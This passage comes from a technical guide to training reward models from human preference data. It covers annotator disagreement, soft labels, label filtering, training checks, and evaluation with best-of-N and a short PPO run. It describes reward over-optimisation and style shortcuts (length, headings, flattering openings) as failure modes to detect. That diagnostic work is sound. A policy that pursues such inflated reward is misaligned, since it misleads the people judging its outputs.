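Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, account for a minority of the disagreements. The samples were small (100 pairs from each dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to test them), and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6). In both datasets, though, length alone is a more common cause than errors, so it would be wrong to treat every disagreement as a mistake.

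Whether a disagreement counts as a mistake also depends on the guidelines. The invented team tells its annotators to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. An annotator who picks the longer one because it feels more thorough has made a mistake. Without that rule, the choice would be a matter of taste, as it is when annotators compare two poems.

A narrow reward gap on a new pair is poor evidence that people would disagree about it, although a Bradley-Terry model should in theory give narrow gaps to pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and tried to identify diverging pairs by their narrow gaps. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even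 when trained on every individual label.

#### Using annotator groups

If the team has background information about its annotators, it can check whether they disagree along group lines. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a statistical model that assumes each group of annotators has its own correct label for every item. In the model, each annotator gives their group's correct label with a probability that measures their competence, and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always pressing the same button. Fitting the model estimates the groups' correct labels and the annotators' competence together. An annotator who often disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group is therefore rated as competent.

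Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, who labelled 500 items with five labels per item. NUTMEG's estimates of annotator competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older method that assumes one correct label for everyone. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting and similar methods lost more of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them.

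On real data, models trained on labels cleaned by NUTMEG predicted each group's politeness ratings better than the alternatives did, but the methods did not differ significantly on offensiveness. The ratings were of single texts, and the study did not include training a reward model.

Smaller groups need more labels per item. In the simulations, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of annotators, while a group of 10% would have needed more than fifteen for the same accuracy. The invented team has three labels on each of 2,000 pairs. If three of its 15 annotators belong to a minority, 48% of those pairs will have no label from any of them. Ivey and colleagues recommend having each group label enough items, instead of simply collecting more labels overall. The team will probably learn more from reading 100 of the 810 split pairs, along with the written reasons,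 than from the model.

### What to do with a split pair

Suppose two annotators prefer A and one prefers B. The team has five options.

| Option | What training receives | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel | A larger vote | Money, and clarity if opinion really is divided |
| Drop the pair | Nothing | Hard cases and evidence of disagreement |
| Majority vote | A, as if all three had agreed | The dissenting view |
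| Soft label | A with weight 2/3, B with weight 1/3 | The difference between a split and a weak shared preference |
| Model the spread | An average and a spread for each answer | Simplicity, since pairs alone aren't enough |

Relabelling works well for correcting mistakes. If each annotator is independently right 84% of the time, a two-to-one majority is also right 84% of the time, no better than a single label. Adding two more labels to such a pair raises the majority's accuracy to 93%. An LLM judge can't replace human annotators on pairs where people may have different preferences. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge declared a winner about as often when annotators' preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when agreement was high (73.1%).

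Dropping pairs that annotators disagree on makes the data look better than it is. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and removed the pair if these spanned more than two steps. This removed 10% of the tasks and raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily, from 0.49 to 0.84. They also dropped the 22% of samples whose average label rounded to zero, such as those labelled −1, −1 and 1, and kappa reached 0.88. Removing outliers and disagreements always raises agreement, so the rise doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. The filtering may still have been sensible for a dataset meant to compare training methods.

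Adding voters to a majority vote corrects labeling mistakes, but when people really disagree, it overstates the majority's preference. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority vote of three people chooses A 65% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.61 instead of 0.41. With fifteen people, the vote chooses A 79% of the time, and the gap grows to 1.31.

Soft labels keep the proportions. The loss for a pair becomes

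loss = −*c* × log P(A preferred) − (1 − *c*) × log P(B preferred)

where *c* is the share of annotators who chose A. At *c* = 2/3, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of ln 2 = 0.69. Training on all three labels separately, each with a weight of one third, comes to exactly the same thing, so a soft label costs nothing extra. Three votes give only a rough estimate of the true share, but the errors average out over many pairs.

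#### Giving each answer a spread

Soft labels still leave one number to express two things. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead give each answer an average reward *r* and a standard deviation *s*, which measures how much people's opinions of it vary. The probability of preferring A is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / √(*s*(A)² + *s*(B)²) )

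where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60% preference could come from averages 0.36 apart with standard deviations of 1, or from averages 0.72 apart with standard deviations of 2. Doubling everything leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale.

Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels to each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. In a hypothetical example with bars at −1 and 1, if 84% of people would place an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high one, their scores must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are always enough. They report better reward models, best-of-N selection and PPO training on four datasets with divided preferences.

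The extra labels in those experiments came from existing reward models and LLM judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect those models' judgments. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for every rating on a scale. This distribution can have two peaks, for example when half of readers love a joke and half find it offensive. Simpler versions have had modest success at spotting divisive pairs. Zhang and colleagues' own model, which predicts an average and a spread, scored an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and predicted preferences no more accurately than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

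For a first reward model, the invented team should use soft labels on split pairs marked as advice or opinion, and get two more labels for each of the other split pairs. If there are 500 of these other pairs, the 1,000 extra labels cost $750 at 75 cents each. The team should also store every individual label with an anonymous annotator number, as Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank recommend, because later methods can use the individual labels, which can't be recovered from an average.

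### Filtering labels with a model

At a larger scale, people can't review every doubtful pair, so teams have models do it. Liu and colleagues' project is the strongest evidence that this can work. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs had brought no improvement. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

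The automatic filter uses two reward models. The first, which is the best model from the earlier human-guided stage, checks each existing label. If it gives the chosen answer a probability above 0.5, the pair skips further labelling. Otherwise, LLMs judge the pair again with similar human-labelled examples in their prompt. The filter keeps a pair only if the second reward model, trained solely on human-verified pairs, also agrees with the original label.

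Reversing discarded pairs improved Liu and colleagues' results at every stage of the project. In the final release, a reward model trained on the 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, and an experimental version that also used reversed pairs averaged 88.6.

The invented team shouldn't copy this on its own labels without checking which is more reliable, the labels or the model. Suppose 84% of its labels are right, its first reward model is right on 76% of pairs, and their errors are independent. In 10,000 pairs, the two will disagree on about 3,230:

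- The label is right and the model wrong on 0.84 × 0.24 = 20.2%, or about 2,020 pairs.
- The label is wrong and the model right on 0.16 × 0.76 = 12.2%, or about 1,220 pairs.

Deleting every pair on which the model and the label disagree would remove more good labels than bad ones, and reversing those labels would add errors. If the model were right on 95% of pairs instead, 78% of the disagreements would be wrong labels. Filtering and reversing improve the labels only when the model is more accurate than they are. That condition was plausible for Liu and colleagues, who applied a strong reward model to public data of very mixed quality, but it is much less plausible for carefully collected human labels.

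The danger is easy to miss because filtering raises the accuracy of the remaining labels, from 84% to 94% in the first case above. But filtering also removes every correct label that the model would have got wrong, and those are the pairs it could have learned from. Pairs from hard questions, where a plausible answer contains a subtle error, are the most likely to be removed.

Minority views disappear in the same way. If 600 of 1,000 labels on a kind of opinion question favour one style and 400 favour the other, a filter that prefers the first style deletes all 400. The remaining labels are unanimous, so training can widen the reward gap between the styles without limit, when it should have stopped at 0.41. Reversing the 400 labels would be worse. Liu and colleagues' benchmark gains don't rule this out, because a benchmark with one right answer per item can't show whether a minority preference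 has been lost.

A model's scores are more useful for choosing which labels a person should recheck. The invented team can train on four-fifths of its pairs, score the remaining fifth, and repeat with each of the other fifths, so that every pair gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. The team then sends the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps, along with 100 random pairs for comparison, to a second annotator who sees neither the old labels nor the scores. If the second annotator overturns 40% of the suspicious labels and 27% of the random ones, the scores are helping to find real problems, though most of the suspicious labels still stand.

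## Using a first training run to test the data

The first training run costs far less than the labels, and its errors can reveal faults in the data that earlier checks missed. The hypothetical team should treat the resulting reward model as a test of the data and expect to replace it.

The team divides its 10,000 pairs by prompt. It trains on 8,000, uses 850 to choose settings, and keeps 1,150 for testing, including the 250 refusal pairs it set aside earlier.

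### Checks before the run

Most software faults in reward-model training raise no error and only make the scores worse. Four quick checks catch the common ones:

1. Turn a few tokenized pairs back into text and read them. The starting model's chat markers should each appear where its format puts them, and the marker that ends the answer should be present.
2. Score a short answer alone, then again in a batch with longer ones. Training software fills out short inputs with padding tokens. If the score changes by more than a rounding error, the model may be reading it from the padding.
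3. Look at the loss before the first update. An untrained final layer should give gaps near zero and therefore a loss near 0.69.
4. Train repeatedly on just 32 pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model can memorise them easily, so the loss should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, something in the code is broken.

The team should also count how many pairs exceed the length limit, because truncation removes the end of the answer and the end marker.

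### Settings for the run

These starting values come mostly from published experiments on models of about the same size.

| Setting | Starting value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 4,096 tokens, raised if it cuts off more than a few pairs | Melikidze and colleagues |
| Learning rate | 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00002, with 0.000003 as the first guess | Malik and colleagues |
| Batch size | 128 pairs per update, or 64 for a small dataset | Melikidze and colleagues for 128 |
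| Passes through the data | One and two | Malik and colleagues |
| Random seeds | Three for the final settings | The spread between seeds, shown below |
| Saved copies | One every 20 updates | Ahrabian and colleagues |

With 8,000 training pairs and 128 pairs per update, one pass takes only 63 updates, which leaves few saved copies of the model to choose from. Halving the batch size doubles the number of updates. Melikidze and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, so the team should search for its own learning rate using the training method it plans to use.

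The team keeps the saved copy with the highest accuracy on the 850 tuning pairs. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on human-verified gold pairs, which is sensible if the gold set is large. The invented team has only 200 gold pairs, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is 2.8 points, too large to tell neighbouring copies apart. If the team used the gold set to choose a copy, it would also no longer be an independent test.

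### One pass through the data or two

Developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch, a single pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues tested this practice by training models for one, two and three epochs and scoring them on RewardBench 2.

| Starting model and pairs | Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (supervised), Tülu pairs | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
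| Tülu 3 8B (supervised), Tülu pairs | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B (supervised), Tülu pairs | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B (supervised), Skywork pairs | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Tülu pairs | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

With the Tülu model and pairs, a second pass added about 3 points at the two lower learning rates but made the results worse at the highest rate. The gains in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. A third pass never beat the second, so Malik and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments.

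Of their 18 best reward models, one for each combination of starting model and data, 8 had two passes. You would expect about that many if they had tried one and two passes equally often and the number of passes made no difference. This shows that a second pass is usually safe, but it doesn't show that a second pass is usually better. Extra passes did not harm reinforcement learning either. One reward model trained for three passes at the highest rate scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, yet its policy finished within half a point of the best.

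These datasets had 80,000 pairs or more. A model can memorise 8,000 pairs faster, so the invented team should try two passes but watch the loss on the tuning pairs. If that loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, the model is memorising individual pairs.

### How much scores vary by chance

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting weights of the new layer, produce different reward models. Melikidze and colleagues trained the same reward model with five seeds and measured the standard deviation of the scores on RewardBench 2. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how far apart the scores of two single runs should be before the team takes the difference seriously. This threshold is twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs, or 2 × √2 × the standard deviation they measured.

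| RewardBench 2 domain | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Factuality | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Staying on topic | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 8.5 |
| Precise instructions | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Safety | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Ties | 7.2 | 20.4 |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but they are enough to show that a team learns very little if it changes its data, trains once and sees its mathematics score rise by 5 points. Averaging three seeds for each version of the data divides the figures in the last column by √3, so a 5-point rise in mathematics would then be just large enough to notice.

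When the same researchers repeated the run with a fixed seed, the standard deviation of the average fell to 0.4 points. Fixing the seed makes a run easier to reproduce, but its score can still be high by chance.

### Whether more labels would help

To find out whether more labels would improve the reward model, the team trains on a quarter, a half and all of its 8,000 training pairs. Each smaller set is part of the next larger one, and the team evaluates every model on the same 1,150 test pairs. Here are two invented outcomes, each averaged over three seeds.

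| Training pairs | Accuracy, rising curve | Accuracy, flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| 4,000 | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| 8,000 | 73.2% | 72.8% |

In the rising case, each doubling of the data adds about 2.5 points. Another doubling would probably add a little less, since returns tend to shrink. It would cost $12,660, the same as the first labelling, which is at least $5,000 a point. The team can decide whether a point is worth that much.

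The curve may be flat because accuracy is near its ceiling, which annotators' disagreement puts between 73% and 84% for this team. The starting model may also lack an ability that the remaining pairs require, or the new pairs may repeat what the old ones taught. To test whether the starting model is the limit, the team can train a stronger one on the same 8,000 pairs. To test for repetition, it should draw a separate curve for each category. If refusals are still improving while the many factual questions have levelled off, new labels should go to refusals.

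Accuracy can also flatten while the gaps keep improving, as Wu's swapped-label experiment suggests, so the team should plot the test loss too.

A curve from one training method is a poor guide to how much data another needs. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, DPO trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat DPO trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 just to match the full set. A team that bought only as many labels as DPO needs could have too few for its reward model.

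### Accuracy by task and by agreement

Before looking at overall test accuracy, the team should break the test pairs down by task and compare its model's accuracy on each task with two baselines on the same pairs: always choosing the longer answer, and a reward model trained only on public pairs. If the model trained on public pairs does as well on coding questions, the team's coding labels did not measurably improve accuracy on them.

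The team next breaks down the results by annotator agreement. Only about 230 of the test pairs have three labels, so the team uses the models it trained on four-fifths of the data at a time. Each model scored the fifth it hadn't trained on, so together they cover all 2,000 triple-labelled pairs. Suppose the models match the majority label on 84% of the 1,190 unanimous pairs and 62% of the 810 split ones.

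The model's 62% accuracy on split pairs is low, but it isn't the main problem. If every split were random, no model could exceed 50% except by luck. If every split came from independent mistakes that all annotators make equally often, even a perfect model would match the majority only 84% of the time. Since 62% is well above chance, the splits contain some shared preference, though it could be a preference for long answers.

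The 190 unanimous pairs that the models got wrong matter more. Three people agreed on each label, so it is probably right, or at least reflects what the annotators want. The team should read a hundred of these pairs and sort the errors by kind, because they are the best guide a small team has to what to label next.

### The gold set

The team verified the answers to the gold pairs itself, so these pairs can reveal mistakes that annotators share. A reward model that learned such a mistake does well on ordinary test pairs, because their labels contain the same mistake.

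Several annotators labeled each gold pair, so the team can compare the reward model's errors with the annotators' errors. Suppose most annotators chose the wrong answer on 24 of the 200 pairs.

| Most annotators were | Gold pairs | Reward model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 176 | 21 (12%) |
| Wrong | 24 | 19 (79%) |

The 40 errors give an accuracy of 80%, but the errors in the two rows need different fixes. On the 19 pairs in the second row, the reward model has learned the annotators' mistake, and more labels of the same kind would only reinforce it. The team has to revisit the guidelines or the annotators it hired. The 21 errors in the first row come from the reward model itself, and more varied pairs or a better starting model might fix them.

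### Answers that look better than they are

The team can test for a length shortcut by splitting the test pairs according to which answer is longer. Suppose the reward model is right on 86% of pairs whose better answer is longer and 54% of those whose better answer is shorter. If longer answers win 62% of the pairs, overall accuracy is a respectable 74%, even though the model is only slightly better than chance when the better answer is shorter. The annotators' labels lean towards longer answers, so the team should repeat the split on the gold pairs before concluding that training caused the shortcut.

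RM-Bench, a public benchmark from 2024, tests for the same weakness with answers that differ in style and length. Liu and colleagues ran many open reward models on it and on the first RewardBench.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 64.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 |

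The 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 10 points lower than the 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench but only 1 point lower on RM-Bench. The two 8-billion-parameter models score almost the same on RewardBench but differ by 18 points on RM-Bench. RM-Bench also tests small differences in content, so style doesn't explain all of these differences. Still, a high score on an easier benchmark doesn't rule out a style problem.

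An editing test isolates the cause better. The team copies 100 answers and adds headings and a closing summary to each copy, keeping the content the same. If the edited versions score 0.8 higher on average, and the usual gap between a chosen and a rejected answer is 1.0, then a policy can gain almost as much reward from these additions as from a real improvement.

### Equally good answers

Some questions have several right answers, and the reward model should score those answers about the same. If a user asks for the name of a South American country and the reward model gives Peru 3.0, Bolivia 1.0 and Portugal 0.6, it ranks both right answers above the wrong one. But Peru beats Bolivia by 2.0, while Bolivia beats Portugal by only 0.4. Reinforcement learning would much more quickly teach the policy to always say "Peru" than to stop saying "Portugal".

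The ties domain of RewardBench 2 measures this, but it has only 102 prompts, and its scores varied far more across seeds than those of any other domain. The team can also write 50 such questions and compare the gaps directly. It should average the results over its three seeds before drawing conclusions.

### Best-of-N on the policy's own answers

All the tests so far use pairs that the team selected, whereas best-of-N candidates come from one policy and are usually more alike.

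Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across the 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested. They had the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and open-ended chat. The benchmark's factuality domain was the most predictive. Its mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and coding especially well. The domains for ties and staying on topic were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measured those skills.

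They deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. Stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which one the reward model picked, so the results no longer showed which reward models were good. The invented team should likewise use prompts on which its policy's answers vary in quality.

A correlation across 113 models does not guarantee that a particular reward model will work on a particular product, so people should judge the answers it selects. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. It studies agents that operate a computer and must repair damage they caused, such as posting a confidential file in a public channel. The researchers trained a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,130 comparisons of repair plans. For each of 50 tasks, an agent wrote 10 plans and carried out the one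 the reward model scored highest. People who compared the complete repairs preferred this agent to the same agent without the added planning step an estimated 67% of the time.

That is encouraging for small projects, especially since the annotators agreed very little (kappa of 0.15). But the comparison doesn't show how much the reward model contributed, because writing several plans may help regardless of which one the agent uses. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 pick a plan using written criteria, and that version beat the plain agent an estimated 61% of the time. The reward model's advantage over this alternative was therefore much smaller than over the plain agent.

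The right control for the reward model's top-scoring answer is a random choice from the same candidates. Suppose a team samples 16 answers to each of 200 held-out prompts and shows people the top-scoring answer next to a random one of the other 15, without saying which is which. If people prefer the top-scoring answer 128 times, or 64%, the result is about four standard errors above chance. The team should then read the winning answers for common traits. If nearly all of them are longer than average or open by praising the question, the reward model is selecting for that trait as well.

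### How far apart the scores are

A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that how much the scores vary across a policy's answers to the same prompt also matters. Malik and colleagues cite this result as a reason to look at the distribution of scores as well as accuracy.

An invented policy shows why. It gives one of three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them.

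| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | True quality | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 20% | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Excellent | 20% | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Model 1 orders all three pairs correctly. Model 2 puts the decent answer above the excellent one, so it gets only two of three. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update changes the weight behind each answer in proportion to

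probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

Under model 1 the average score is 0.06, so the push towards the excellent answer is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.06) = 0.028. Under model 2 the average is 0.6, so the push is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. Model 2 is less accurate, but it pushes almost three times as strongly because it clearly separates both good answers from the poor one. When all three answers are included in the calculation, the policy's average quality at first rises about eight times as fast with model 2.

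With enough training, model 1 would produce the better policy, since its policy would slowly approach the excellent answer while model 2's would settle on the decent one. But real runs stop long before that, and the penalty for moving away from the initial policy can cancel out a weak reward signal.

Many training systems rescale the reward model's scores, which corrects for score gaps that are equally narrow on every prompt. Using the same scale for all prompts doesn't help when the gaps are wide on some and narrow on others, because the policy then learns mostly from the prompts with wide gaps.

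The team can measure this with the 16 answers it already has for each prompt. It calculates the standard deviation of the scores within each prompt, picks the prompts where it is smallest, and asks people to compare the top-scoring and bottom-scoring answers to each. If the two scores differ by 0.2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the top answer about 55% of the time. If they prefer it 80% of the time, the model is giving similar scores to answers that differ a lot in quality, most likely because of noisy labels or a lack of on-policy pairs. If people split about evenly, the answers are similar in quality and the narrow spread is correct.

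### A short trial of reinforcement learning

Passing all these tests doesn't guarantee a good policy, and neither would passing more benchmarks. In the PPO experiment described earlier, Malik and colleagues also tested their 17 reward models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark. The reward models built on Llama Instruct scored about as well as the others or better on all three, but the policies trained with them were worse.

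Melikidze and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2026. They considered labeling their answers with either an LLM judge, which scored 74.4 on RewardBench 2, or a Skywork reward model, which scored 83.9. In early experiments, the reward model's labels led to significantly worse fine-tuned policies, so they used the judge. They published no figures for this comparison and did not explain the result, and they trained their policies on the labels with DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The result is a reason to run a trial, but it doesn't prove that good benchmark scores are harmful.

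If the scores will drive reinforcement learning, the invented team therefore finishes with a short training run. The team saves the policy at three points, and people compare each saved version's answers with the initial policy's on 200 prompts that weren't used in training. For PPO on an 8-billion-parameter policy, Malik and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000003 that fell steadily to zero and a coefficient of 0.05 on the penalty for moving away from the initial policy.

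| Updates | Rise in average score | Preference the scores predict | Preference people showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 65% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 77% | 66% |
| 400 | 2.3 | 91% | 57% |

The third column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the rise in score to predict a preference rate, which can be compared with people's actual preferences. The prediction is approximate because the gap in scores varies between prompts. After 100 updates, it is within the margin of error. After 400, the predicted rate is 91% but the actual rate is 57%, which is over-optimisation.

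With 200 prompts, each figure in the last column could be off by about 7 points, so the fall from 66% to 57% isn't conclusive. The team has raters compare the policies from updates 200 and 400 directly, and the raters prefer the earlier one on 120 of 200 prompts, which is 2.8 standard errors from an even split. The team keeps the policy from update 200 and reads the later answers to see what the reward model overrated. At 75 cents a comparison, all 800 judgements cost $600.

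### From symptom to cause

Several faults can produce the same symptom, so the causes below are the ones to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to return to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near 0.69, even on 32 pairs | Wrong chat format, score read from padding, or a fault in the training code | Checks before the run |
| Training loss falls while tuning loss rises | Too many passes, too high a learning rate, or near-duplicate pairs | Training settings, then duplicate removal |
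| Test accuracy above 84% | Test prompts in the training set | Splitting the data |
| One task far below the others | Too few pairs, or an ability the starting model lacks | Gathering prompts, then the starting model |
| Good on test pairs, poor on gold pairs | A mistake the annotators share | Guidelines and annotator training |
| Near guessing when the better answer is shorter | Length shortcut | Label checks, then pairs with short winners |
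| Right answers score far apart | Too few pairs with several good answers, or an unlucky seed | More seeds, then gathering answers |
| Narrow scores on answers people can tell apart | Noisy labels or too few on-policy pairs | Label checks, then gathering answers |
| Top of 16 no better than a random answer | Pairs unlike the policy's own answers | Gathering answers |
| Policy's score rises but people see no early gain | Starting model from another lineage, or prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning | Starting model, then prompts |
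| People see a gain that later disappears | Over-optimisation | Stop earlier, then label the later policy's answers |

When several symptoms appear together, the team should repair the earliest step first, because a fault in the guidelines can cause both a length shortcut and a poor gold score. It should make one change at a time and retrain with the same seeds after each. After several rounds, the team will have adapted its choices to the 1,150 test pairs, and accuracy on them will start to overstate the model's accuracy on new pairs. A few hundred freshly labelled pairs that nobody has used for any decision give a fair final figure.
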